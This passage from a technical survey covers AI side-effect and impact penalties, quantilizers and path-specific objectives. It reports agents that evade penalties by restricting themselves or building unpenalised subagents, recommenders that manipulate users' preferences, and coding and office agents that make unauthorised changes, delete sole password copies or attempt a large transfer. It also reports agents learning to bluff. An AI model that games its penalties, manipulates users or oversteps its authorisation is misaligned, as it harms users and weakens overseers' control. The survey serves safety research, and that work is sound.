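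The experiments compared a plain agent, an agent with a reward for reversibility, and agents with the future-task reward, with and without the baseline. One version computed the future-task values exactly and estimated the reward from ten sampled tasks. The other used a universal value function approximator, a neural network that takes a state and a goal and estimates how valuable the state is for reaching the goal. The table shows the average number of interferences or side effects per episode over the last 1,000 episodes of training.

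| Auxiliary reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | too large |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | too large |
| Future tasks, network, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

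The reward for reversibility works only in Vase, where the agent can finish without doing anything irreversible. In the coin worlds, the agent loses that reward as soon as it picks up a coin, and then gains nothing by sparing the boxes. It passes Sushi for the same reason as the unreachability penalty did. The exact future-task agent with a baseline is the only one that avoids both side effects and interference in every world where it could run, but it ran out of memory in the largest one.

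The network handled that world but still caused about a third of the plain agent's side effects. The baseline matters only in Sushi, the only one of these worlds where something moves by itself.

None of the five worlds contains a delayed effect like the wind in the doorway, and the experiments did not include an agent with the stepwise baseline. The recommendation to prefer the inaction baseline therefore rests on the door example, not on these results. The argument from the example is valid for the incentives it describes, but the paper leaves open the empirical question of how often such cases come up compared with cases of harmful offsetting.

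### A robot that gives up going south

An agent can also reduce its penalty by changing what it could have done. Stuart Armstrong illustrates this with a robot, a blue button and a red button. The robot gets a discounted reward of 1 for reaching the blue button. The attainable utility penalty compares how well the robot could pursue another goal, here standing on the red button, after its action and after a noop. If the robot moves from 7 squares away from the red button to 6, for example, its penalty is $\gamma^6 - \gamma^7$.

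The robot starts 7 squares from the red button. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 moves and passes within 3 squares of the red one. A longer route takes 46 moves and reaches 30 squares from the red button. When the robot's penalties along part of a route are added up, most of the terms cancel. On the direct route, the robot goes from 7 squares away to 3 and back to 7, so its total penalty is $2(\gamma^3 - \gamma^7)$. On the long route, the total is $2(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{30})$.

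Suppose the robot can now block its own southward moves for a while without using up a turn. It needs a southward move to get onto the red button. If it blocks them for 14 turns, the quickest way to the red button is to go to the square above it, wait, and move south on turn 15. The value of the red-button goal drops from $\gamma^7$ to $\gamma^{15}$, and the robot incurs a penalty equal to the difference once.

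After that it can take the direct route for free. Whether it steps towards the red button or away from it, it could not press the button before turn 15, and 14 turns are just enough for this to remain true until it reaches the blue one. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a penalty weight of 1, the totals are:

| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct route | 0.663 | 0.318 | 0.345 |
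| Long way round | 0.094 | 0.967 | −0.873 |
| Block south, then direct route | 0.663 | 0.235 | 0.428 |

The robot does best by restricting itself, and the effect is stronger with $\gamma = 0.9$. The direct route then totals −0.07, so the penalty would keep the robot where it is. Blocking south first raises the total to 0.16, so the robot sets off.

Armstrong calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up reward now to limit its own choices later. People sometimes do this to resist temptation, by locking away the biscuits, for example. The robot's case is odder, because going south to the red button is an option it had but would never have taken. Anyone who controls the block can demand reward in exchange for it, so an agent like this can lose reward and gain nothing.

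The starting-state and inaction baselines have the same problem, so it doesn't arise only because the stepwise baseline starts afresh at every turn. In both, the imagined robot stays 7 squares from the red button, and the real one incurs a penalty whenever it could reach the button in more or fewer than 7 turns. The real robot therefore gains by making sure that it can't get there in fewer than 7.

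Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, traces the problem to the deviation measure. Attainable utility measures how well the agent could do if it chose the best of its available actions, so it changes when the agent removes some of them. A measure that only compares features of the two states does not depend on the agent's options. It is a reward for being in certain states at certain times under the starting-state or inaction baseline, and a reward that depends on the current and previous states under the stepwise baseline. The agent gains nothing in either case by having fewer actions.

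Armstrong adds, however, that the distinction between removing an action and changing the state is partly a matter of notation. A designer can say that the robot has entered a state in which the command "south" has the same effect as some other command, instead of saying that it can no longer go south. The set of actions then never changes, so the robot counts as consistent and merely prefers to be in a state where some moves don't work. Its behaviour is the same under either description, so Armstrong concludes that maximising a reward function is not enough to make an agent time-consistent in practice.

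In the comments on *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, a reader suggests that the answer depends on who computes the penalty. If an evaluator outside the agent kept calculating as if the robot were free to move south, the block would not reduce the robot's penalty. The trick works only if the evaluator takes the block into account. But then the agent could go further and announce that it will never take any action with more than the minimum penalty. An evaluator that believed this would drop all the other actions from its calculation, which would remove most of the penalty.

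The reader's suggestion works for promises and self-imposed rules but is less attractive for real changes in what the agent can do. If the robot breaks its own legs, an evaluator that still assumes it can walk will miss the kind of loss that attainable utility is meant to detect.

### Handing the work to another agent

The second way to defeat the comparison is to build another agent, which Armstrong calls a subagent. He argues that the stepwise baseline then has nothing to measure.

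The argument in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* takes only a few steps.

1. The agent builds a subagent that pursues the same task reward but has no impact penalty.
2. From then on, the agent itself takes only noops.
3. The stepwise baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had taken a noop instead of its last action. Its last action was a noop, so the baseline state and the real state are identical.
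4. Any measure of the distance between two identical states gives zero. The subagent can do whatever it likes, as long as the agent remains able to take noops.

This holds for every deviation measure in a deterministic environment. If the designer simulates the baseline with fresh random draws, some penalty remains, but part of it comes only from the environment's randomness.

The inaction baseline does not collapse in this way, because the agent's actions do not affect it. If the agent had done nothing since the start, there would be no subagent, so everything the subagent changes is a difference between the two worlds. The penalty then depends on whether the measure refers to the agent itself. Armstrong calls measures that do so indexical. The long list of variables that he and Levinstein proposed, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, is not indexical. If the subagent alters those variables,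 the penalty is the same as if the agent had altered them itself.

Relative reachability and attainable utility are indexical, since they concern what this particular agent could do. For them, Armstrong's conclusions depend on whether the measure counts losses or gains:

| What the measure counts | Stepwise baseline, no rollouts | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in features of the world | no penalty left | penalty intact |
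| Abilities the agent has lost | no penalty left | penalty intact |
| Abilities the agent has gained | no penalty left | penalty mostly gone |

A penalty on gains in effect penalizes the agent for becoming more powerful. The agent can evade it through a subagent that takes control of a warehouse and locks the original agent out, which leaves the original agent exactly as weak as it would have been. A penalty on losses is harder to evade, because if the subagent smashes a vase, the original agent can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole.

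Krakovna first replied in the comments that the stepwise baseline without rollouts misses all delayed effects, so an example without a subagent is enough to show that it fails. With rollouts, when the agent builds the subagent, the designer compares a future in which the subagent does its work with one in which it doesn't exist. The agent is penalized at that moment for whatever the subagent is going to do, provided that the measure registers it.

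It did not in Armstrong's example, where the auxiliary reward was for the agent itself to press a red button and the subagent never went near the button. Krakovna suggests choosing auxiliary rewards that a subagent can hardly avoid collecting. One such reward could be given for reaching any state other than the one just before the agent built the subagent. The world stays in that state if the agent does nothing, but a subagent will sooner or later do something, which triggers the penalty.

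Armstrong made two objections to this. First, he thought it would require a general way of recognising subagents, which he considers an unsolved and perhaps unsolvable problem. Krakovna answered that the designer only has to recognise the starting state. His second, more serious objection is that building a subagent has to incur a larger penalty than the safe ways of doing the task. Every useful action incurs some penalty, and the designer will have set the penalty's weight low enough for the agent to do something. The penalty for building a subagent may well be smaller than for the safe ways, since the agent incurs it only once and the subagent can arrange its conduct very precisely to keep it small.

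Krakovna agreed that the comparison matters and gave a case where building a subagent would indeed incur a smaller penalty. A car on a winding road crashes if the driver does nothing at a bend. With rollouts, an agent that drives the car itself can be penalized at every bend for turning the wheel, because each turn prevents a crash that would have happened by default. If the agent builds a subagent to drive, it compares the journey with leaving the car parked only once, at the start, and neither future contains a crash. Building a subagent thus replaces the stepwise baseline with an inaction baseline that starts at that moment. Krakovna regards the repeated penalties as a general, unsolved fault of inaction rollouts.

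The exchange settles the simple cases, where the answer follows from the definitions. Without rollouts, the stepwise baseline gives no protection against subagents. The inaction baseline protects against them if the measure concerns the world or counts only losses. With rollouts, the outcome depends on the auxiliary rewards, the penalty weight and the agent's other options, and neither side has shown that a designer can always make creating a subagent the worse choice for the agent.

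If the penalty counted only losses, the robot would also no longer benefit from its block on southward moves, because giving up an ability could only add to the penalty. This holds at least when the block does not affect the inaction baseline. But counting only losses would bring back the problem of the off switch.

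## When doing nothing is not a neutral default

Every baseline built from noops assumes that the agent could stop at any moment without bad consequences. This is true of most cleaning robots but, as Lindner and colleagues point out, not of an agent in continuous control of a machine. A car on a motorway, for example, will probably crash if its driver does nothing.

### Coffee on a winding road

In the revised version of their paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. An agent with the stepwise baseline receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash too.

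A penalty measured against a crash misses almost any lesser damage, and it can even give the agent a reason to do some. Suppose the deviation measure counts two things, whether the car is intact and whether the coffee cup is full. At a bend, one noop leads to a wrecked car and an empty cup. If the agent takes the bend instead, a penalty on losses relative to that outcome is zero, whether or not the coffee spills. A penalty on all change is 2 if the cup stays full and 1 if the coffee spills, so the agent does better by tipping the cup over. Inaction rollouts only make these penalties smaller, because in the rollout from the real state the car crashes at the next bend.

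The inaction baseline avoids this if the car was parked when the agent started, since the cup in the parked car would still be full. But Lindner and colleagues note that an agent may take over from a human driver while the car is moving. If the agent then did nothing, the car would crash, so the baseline contains a wreck for the rest of the journey, and no damage to the car or its contents can make the real world worse than that.

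An agent that does nothing also leaves its own earlier effects in place, such as a door it opened on the way to the store. Lindner and colleagues, like Krakovna, want the agent to undo effects that were only a means to the task but keep the task's results, and they suggest using a causal graph to tell the two apart. If the goal is "vase off the belt", the vase stays whole because the agent reached the goal, so the agent must leave it whole. If the goal is "at the store", the open door is a step towards the goal, so the agent may close it.

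This rule requires a causal graph of the environment and a task with a definite goal state. Lindner and colleagues leave other kinds of task as an open problem. The rule would also protect the goal's bad consequences, not just its good ones. If a robot's task is to light a fire and the fire starts to scorch the rug, the scorching is a consequence of the goal, so the robot would not be allowed to move the rug.

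### Rain and hurricanes

Doing nothing can be safe and still be a poor baseline. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small disturbances grow until they affect the whole system. If a robot crosses a room, the weather some weeks later will differ from what it would have been if the robot had stood still.

The earlier example of the robot and the vase shows how this affects an impact penalty. Without a penalty, the robot earns 6 by walking through the vase and 4 by walking around it. Suppose that any walk changes 1,000 features of the later weather, that breaking the vase changes one more feature, and that the penalty is $\beta$ for each feature that differs from the baseline. The robot's total is then $6 - 1001\beta$ through the vase, $4 - 1000\beta$ around it, and 0 if it stands still. It prefers the detour to the direct path only if $\beta$ is above 2, but it stands still once $\beta$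 is above about 0.006, so no value of $\beta$ makes it walk around the vase.

Lindner and colleagues call this an inaction incentive. The agent either does nothing or has a penalty weight so low that the penalty prevents very little. They add that the problem is serious only if the environment is sensitive to actions an agent needs for many tasks, such as moving. If it is sensitive only to actions like firing a weapon, a high penalty does no harm.

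Better foresight makes the incentive stronger. An agent with a powerful physics engine can predict many differences between the two futures that an agent unable to predict the weather would miss. Designers can't solve this by limiting the agent's foresight, because the agent also needs it to avoid side effects. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed ignoring fine details, but Lindner and colleagues reply that chaotic changes can also affect coarse features, including the weather itself. A very capable agent might also benefit from changing how it represents the world, and the designers would then no longer control the level of detail.

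Lindner and colleagues conclude that the deviation measure must distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. Usually it doesn't matter if an agent changes the weather by moving around, but it would matter if the agent caused a hurricane. Comparing probabilities instead of single futures would remove much of the problem, because a walk across a room is about as likely to prevent a hurricane as to cause one. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that worked this way.

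### What happens and what should happen

A commenter on Vika's post suggested that an impact measure should also account for whether the baseline itself is good. The measure should penalize an agent for departing from a good baseline, but not for departing from a bad one, such as one in which a car runs over a pedestrian.

Krakovna replied that the baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. It is meant to filter out effects the agent did not cause, so that the agent has no incentive to interfere with them. To say what should happen, people would usually have to provide information about each environment, which impact measures try to avoid. Turner asked how anyone would know what should happen.

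The commenter still felt that killing someone by doing nothing differs from not killing someone by doing nothing. Krakovna answered that impact measures don't involve such judgements. If someone dies and the agent was never deployed, the death is not part of the agent's impact. She thought the intuition came partly from the word "killing", which already implies responsibility.

This is a good answer for an agent that was never deployed, but it doesn't cover an agent that is already driving. Krakovna's defence concerns a world in which the agent never got into the car, while the stepwise baseline uses one in which the agent lets go of the wheel at a bend.

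Her answer also assumes that someone can say when the default begins. In a grid world, it begins with the first step of the episode. But suppose an agent has been driving a delivery van every day for three years. If the default begins on the day of installation, the baseline contains three years of missing deliveries, and nobody could say what the customers would have done instead. If it begins each morning, the agent is no longer penalized for a gate it left open the night before. If it begins at each action, the van in the baseline crashes at the next bend. The starting time therefore determines which of the agent's effects count, and choosing a noop as the default does not settle when it should start.

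### Other defaults

One alternative to the noop is a safe policy written by experts. For the car, Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road. The coffee stays in the cup under that baseline, so the agent is penalized for spilling it. But they expect such a policy to be hard to define without reference to the task, and Lindner and colleagues warn that writing one takes a lot of time and is not always possible. A rule for following the road also has to handle fog, red lights and ambulances, so its designer would have to write much of a driving program. Lindner and colleagues consider this an open problem that researchers must solve before they can use impact penalties for continuous control.

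The default could also be a learned policy. Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy and using it in place of the noop at every step, so that the agent would in effect improve on a mediocre driver. He did not develop the idea. The baseline would include the mediocre driver's mistakes. If that driver usually spills the coffee, the agent can usually spill it without penalty, and a penalty on any change, even an improvement, would discourage it from driving more carefully. The designer also needs a reward or a set of examples to train the weaker policy, and these may omit the same side effects as the original reward.

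#### What people expected

A designer could instead compare the agent's conduct with what people expected it to do. This fits how people judge other drivers. Under the stepwise baseline, the alternative to driving normally is passing out at the wheel, so every ordinary driver has a huge impact on traffic by not causing a pile-up. Under the inaction baseline, the alternative is never having left the garage, so every driver has an impact by being on the road. Most people would count neither as an impact because they expect others to drive normally, but they would notice the impact of a driver who passed out.

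However, this baseline is also a counterfactual, since someone has to work out what would have happened if everything had gone as expected. It also requires a lot of information from people, who may disagree with one another or even with themselves. For example, someone surprised by a friend's behaviour may also feel they should have seen it coming. Expectations also change with experience, so if the agent spills coffee every day, people will come to expect it and the spills will stop counting as impact.

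#### Quantilizers

The default can also be a range of ordinary actions. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this idea to design the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. An agent that looks for the most profitable plan might well find one that causes a crash. A quantilizer instead picks at random from the better of the actions people ordinarily take.

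Let $P(a)$ be the base distribution, for instance the probability that a human trader would take action $a$. The designer chooses a fraction $q$ between 0 and 1.

1. The quantilizer ranks all actions by how well they score on its task.
2. It keeps the best ones, going down the ranking until their probabilities under $P$ add up to $q$. (If the last action would take the sum above $q$, it keeps only part of that action's probability.)
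3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their probabilities under $P$.

Let $Q(a)$ be the probability that the quantilizer takes action $a$. This is $P(a)/q$ for the actions it keeps and 0 for those it discards, so it is never more than $P(a)/q$. Now let $c(a)$ be any cost that is never negative, including one that nobody has thought of. Multiplying by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

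$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a P(a)\,c(a)$$

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely trading plans, one of which crashes the market, and $q$ is 0.05. The quantilizer picks at random from the 50 most profitable plans. If the disastrous plan is the most profitable, an agent that maximises profit will choose it, whereas the quantilizer chooses it with probability 1/50.

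This guarantee requires no noop, no measure of impact and no model of what would otherwise have happened. But its value depends on the base distribution. Ordinary driving includes steering around bends, but also speeding and using a phone at the wheel, and a quantilizer may do these things up to $1/q$ times as often as people do. The same limit applies to rare successes, so if one person in a million would think of a brilliant plan, a quantilizer with $q = 0.05$ finds it at most once in 50,000 attempts.

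The bound also weakens if the quantilizer makes many choices in a row. With $q = 0.1$, a particular sequence of ten actions can be up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the base distribution. To avoid this, the quantilizer has to choose a whole plan at once, which requires a base distribution over whole plans. Krakovna and colleagues note that quantilization can help prevent side effects but does not provide a way to measure them.

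### Stopping halfway through a task

Language-model agents act by calling software tools, for instance to edit files or send emails. The obvious noop for such an agent is to make no further tool calls, but this may not stop everything. *Airlock* (2026) notes that in LangGraph, a framework for building such agents, a tool call may already have started when someone cancels a run.

Stopping partway through a task can also cause harm. Suppose an agent is renaming a function that appears in seven files and stops after three. The program no longer runs, although it worked before the agent started and would have worked if the agent had finished. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an early irreversible action can limit which corrections are possible later. Inaction may therefore be clearly harmless only before the agent makes its first change.

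Undoing the work so far is not always safe either. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) finds that when users falsely accuse agents of making a mistake, the agents often damage correct work by trying to fix it. In runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, this over-correction fell by about 72% when a gate blocked destructive actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time.

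A user may also change a request while the agent is working on it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web agents based on six models on tasks where the user added to, revised or withdrew a request partway through. The agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions or failed to reconcile what they had already changed with what the user now wanted.

#### Asking first

The safest default is often to ask the user or let someone else decide. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati adapt the attainable utility penalty to language-model agents by comparing each proposed action with a conservative one, such as deferring.

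*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents act when they should ask, and how often they make changes nobody asked for. It tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both since superseded, on 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the experimenters listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program counted every other change as a violation, apart from minor bookkeeping such as marking an answered email as read. In one task, the user asked for a reply to a client's complaint, and four of the models sent the reply but also commented on a related support ticket.

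The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. The rate was 38.8% in tasks with an ambiguous request and 8.4% in the other tasks. For instance, a request was ambiguous when the user asked the agent to forward an email and two emails fitted the description. In the ambiguous tasks, the instructions told the models to ask instead of guessing, and any change before asking was a violation.

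These figures measure whether the agent had permission, not whether it did harm. The list of authorised changes also specifies what should happen, and it is written separately for each task. Krakovna hoped to avoid this kind of human input. Even with such a list, people do not always agree on what the user authorised. Three annotators judged 106 changes and reached no clear majority on 28 of them.

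The experimenters then told three of the models to stop and ask before contacting anyone outside the organisation or changing anything the user had not named. They tested this rule on 115 of the tasks:

| Model | Unauthorised changes, without the rule | With the rule | Tasks completed, without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% | 5.2% | 95.7% | 79.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2% | 12.2% | 93.9% | 80.0% |
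| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3% | 7.0% | 97.4% | 84.3% |

Asking prevented more than half of the violations, but the models completed fewer tasks. The benchmark automatically counts the 45 ambiguous tasks as completed, so only the completion rate on the other 70 fell, by between 21 and 27 percentage points. However, the benchmark does not simulate the user's answer, so an agent that asks a question cannot finish the task afterwards. In practice, the user would be interrupted, but many of these tasks would still be completed. Without the special rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fewest unauthorised changes of all 11 models, at 5.5%, but it also asked the most unnecessary questions, in 17.3% of the unambiguous tasks.

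*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write and run code. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains rubbish and an old file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four products tested deleted the passwords.

Across 500 scenarios, agents overstepped what the user had authorised in 0.2–4.5% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and in 5.4–27.7% of runs in the three more permissive products. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 1.1% in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. This suggests that asking by default matters a great deal, although the products may differ in other ways. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the others, but Qu and colleagues left out its runs that timed out, which may have improved its figures.

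Agents also fail to ask for confirmation when the stakes are high. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that carried out a mass deletion and a public broadcast without asking. Another agent tried to transfer \$5 million, and the transfer failed only because the account didn't have enough money. An impact penalty that compared this outcome with inaction would be zero, because the money would have stayed in the account either way.

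## Objectives that ignore chosen causal paths

An impact penalty applies to whatever an agent changes, regardless of why the agent changes it. For some parts of the world, the reason matters more. A recommender system that chooses which posts a social network user sees will inevitably influence the user a little, and nobody can specify which preferences the user should end up with. The system's designer can still try to ensure that it has no incentive to change those preferences.

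### Two routes from posts to clicks

A causal influence diagram helps to find out what an agent could gain by influencing something. It is a causal graph with special nodes for the agent's decisions and for its utility. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow into a decision marks something the agent observes before it decides. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw one for a recommender whose utility is the number of clicks:

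- The user's original preferences affect the system's model of the user, and also the preferences the user has later.
- The system's model affects its decision, which is what posts to show.
- The posts affect clicks directly, since people click on what suits them. They also affect the user's later preferences.
- The later preferences affect clicks.

Posts therefore lead to clicks by two routes, and the designers want the system to use only the direct one. If it used the other, it might show posts that stir up strong emotions, because emotional users' clicks are easier to predict.

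An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if influencing that variable is a means for it to gain utility. Let $D$ be the agent's decision, $U$ its utility and $o$ what it has observed. Let $X_d$ be the value that the variable $X$ would take if the decision were $d$. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative decision $d$ gives

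$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid o]$$

On the left, $X$ behaves as if the agent had chosen $d$, while everything else follows from the agent's actual choice. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this in *Incentives from a causal perspective* by giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy influences the world only through $X$, and the other influences it in every other way. The incentive exists if the first copy affects utility.

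*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) introduced a definition of this kind to correct an earlier one, under which an agent has an incentive to control $X$ whenever it would gain by setting $X$ at will. By that standard, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no way of doing so.

The graphical test for the incentive needs no numbers. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to the utility. In the recommender's diagram, the later preferences and the clicks both pass this test. The original preferences don't, because no arrow leads from the posts to them.

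The incentive can arise only if there is such a chain, whatever the equations. Even then, some equations produce it and others may not, and the diagram doesn't show how strong it is. The test also covers only a single decision in a world where nothing else adapts to the agent. Everitt and colleagues give an exception from reinforcement learning, in which a program called the actor chooses actions and another, the critic, scores them by predicting the reward. The actor's utility is the score, so no chain runs from its action through the state of the world to its utility. The actor still behaves as if it were trying to control the world, because the critic keeps adjusting its scores to the rewards that follow.

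Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The recommender then gets no extra reward for changing the user's preferences, but it is still rewarded for finding posts the user would like. The model has to predict what the user would click on with their original preferences. If it was trained on data from people whose preferences earlier posts had already changed, the reward again includes the effect of those posts.

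### Delicate state

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn this idea into a general method. They call a part of the world delicate if it is both subtle, meaning it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning deliberate action can easily do harm there.

A state can be subtle for several reasons. There may be no acceptable ranking of its values, as with political views, or designers may not trust themselves to describe the ranking. The law may forbid a reward based on the state, for instance if the state is a market price the agent could manipulate. If the state is the mechanism that computes the reward, an agent that alters it may escape punishment for doing so. Designers may also want to separate roles, much as judges apply the law without regard to political consequences.

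The method is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions taken for other purposes are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and many influences pull them in different directions.

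### Clicks from a user who never saw the posts

A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that travel along chosen causal paths. The designer constructs it as follows.

1. Divide the state of the world into the delicate part $Z$ and the rest $S$.
2. Choose a baseline policy, and work out how $Z$ would develop if the agent followed it.
3. For each action the agent might take, compute the reward it would receive if $Z$ developed in that way while $S$ responded to the real action.
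4. Train the agent to maximise this reward.

The agent maximises the expected value of $U_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$, where $a$ is the action it is considering, $\pi$ is the policy it expects to follow afterwards, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the delicate state as it would be after the baseline action $\bar a$.

Suppose a recommender can fill a user's week with either varied news or stories that provoke outrage. Some users have broad tastes, and others are hooked on outrage stories.

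| Posts | Clicks per 100 posts, broad tastes | Clicks per 100 posts, hooked | Chance that the user ends up hooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied news | 50 | 30 | 10% |
| Outrage | 40 | 80 | 75% |

Under the ordinary objective, varied news earns 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 30 = 48 clicks and outrage earns 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 80 = 70, so the recommender chooses outrage.

If varied news is the baseline, the path-specific objective fixes the user's chance of being hooked at 10%, whatever the recommender shows. Varied news still gets 48 clicks, but outrage gets only 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 80 = 44, so the recommender chooses varied news. With its full effect included, outrage gets 22 more clicks than varied news. It gains 26 by changing the user's tastes and loses 4 because most users like it less to begin with. The path-specific objective counts only the loss of 4.

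The same figures confirm the instrumental control incentive under the ordinary objective. Outrage is the best choice there, with 70 clicks, but it would get 44 if the user's tastes had developed as they would under varied news.

When the agent makes many decisions, the designer has to cut the arrows to the delicate state from both the agent's actions and the rest of the state. If only the arrows from actions were cut, the agent could still influence the user's tastes indirectly, for example by making the user log in more often. Farquhar and colleagues prove that cutting both kinds of arrow removes any instrumental control incentive on $Z$. The agent acts optimally for a model of the world that lacks these arrows, although the real world still has them.

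A designer can fill in the delicate state in three ways. The most principled is to simulate a trustworthy baseline policy. If that is impossible, the designer can use a rule for how the state tends to develop by itself, or hold it at a fixed value, such as its present one. In all three cases, the value must not depend on the agent's action, because that would restore the causal path that the objective is meant to ignore.

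Several earlier proposals are special cases of this approach. For example, freezing a model of the user's preferences amounts to holding the delicate state fixed. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed, mostly for single decisions, that an agent should maximise a quantity while ignoring its own effect through some channel.

### Ice cream and articles

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method in a small world where an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent earns 1 by taking the long route and 10 by taking the short one, but someone is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into a river.

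An ordinary agent barges and collects a reward of 10. A path-specific agent evaluates its plans as if the person will stay put. In that calculation, barging doesn't clear the short way, so the agent takes the long way. The experimenters scored both agents with a corrected reward that neither agent saw, which subtracts 11 for barging. The ordinary agent scored −1 and the path-specific agent scored 1.

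The experimenters then made the path-specific agent choose at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident. When that happened, its next calculation started from a world with the person already in the river, and it took the short way. Its average corrected reward was 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage, because an agent that never used the short way would have scored lower. But the objective gives the agent no reason to pull the person out.

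The second test simulated article recommendation with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who clicked became more loyal and visited more often, and all users became more interested in whatever they were shown. The recommenders were small neural networks, and every ten steps the best-scoring ones replaced the worst. This selection favored recommenders that had made their users more predictable.

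Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate but loyalty as a fair reward for good service. They computed the score used for selection as if preferences had stayed at their initial values, had followed a simple rule, or had developed under random recommendations. Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, and random recommendations worked slightly better than the other two. Accuracy did not fall noticeably, and loyalty changed as it did under ordinary training. Training took less than 15% longer.

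Preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate recommender caused more because it kept showing users the same topics. In this simulation, preferences are not stable, so removing the incentive did not make the system safe.

### No reason to change it, and no reason to protect it

A path-specific objective removes an agent's reason to change a delicate state but, unlike an impact penalty, does not discourage the change. The agent may still change the state by accident, and may do so systematically if the actions that suit its task happen to have that effect.

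Suppose the recommender can also show crime reports. Users with broad tastes click on 55% of them, and users hooked on outrage click on 30%. Showing crime reports leaves half of all users hooked. For comparison, an impact penalty could equal 50 times the increase in the chance that the user ends up hooked.

| Posts | Ordinary objective | With impact penalty | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|---|
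| Varied news | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Outrage | 70 | 37.5 | 44 |
| Crime reports | 42.5 | 22.5 | 52.5 |

The path-specific recommender chooses crime reports, even though they earn the fewest real clicks, and half of its users end up hooked. An ordinary recommender would avoid crime reports because they lose clicks, but the path-specific one ignores clicks gained or lost through changes in the user's tastes. Farquhar and colleagues describe the same danger for a user whose current views make radicalising content the most interesting.

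A path-specific objective's indifference is useful where an impact penalty would lead the agent to interfere. For example, if an election changes users' tastes, a penalty with a starting-state baseline gives the recommender a reason to change them back, but a path-specific objective doesn't.

### What the designer has to get right

The method requires a correct causal graph. Suppose users also see posts written by their friends, but the designer's graph omits the friends' preferences. The recommender can then gain clicks by changing those preferences, and the objective will count those clicks. Everitt and colleagues observe that designers already know part of the graph, since they choose the agent's objective and what it can observe. The rest of the graph is harder to specify, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it is always clear how to divide the real world into variables.

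When the agent acts more than once, even a correct causal graph is not enough to compute the objective from experiments. Suppose a post makes the user log in more often, which affects both later clicks and later tastes. The objective uses the real number of logins to compute the clicks and the baseline number to compute the tastes, but nobody can observe the same user under both. A simulator can run both cases, but without one the designer needs further assumptions or an approximation.

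The delicate state must also be separable from whatever the agent needs to influence. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) tested this with two small games in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. In the first, one player is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and chooses to defend or retreat. An opponent sees only this choice and then decides whether to attack. The first player gets 2 points for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

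An ordinary agent in the first player's position learns to defend even when it is weak. This bluff earns 2, while an honest retreat would bring an attack and earn 1. Sahbane and colleagues trained another agent with the link from its choice to the opponent's decision removed. This agent could gain nothing by bluffing, so it learned to retreat when weak.

In the second game, one player sees a number and sends a signal to another, who bets on what the number is. The first player's reward depends only on the bet, and is usually higher when the bet is correct but occasionally higher when it is wrong. Cutting the link between the signal and the bet removed the first player's incentive to deceive, but also its incentive to inform. All policies then scored the same, so the first player learned nothing.

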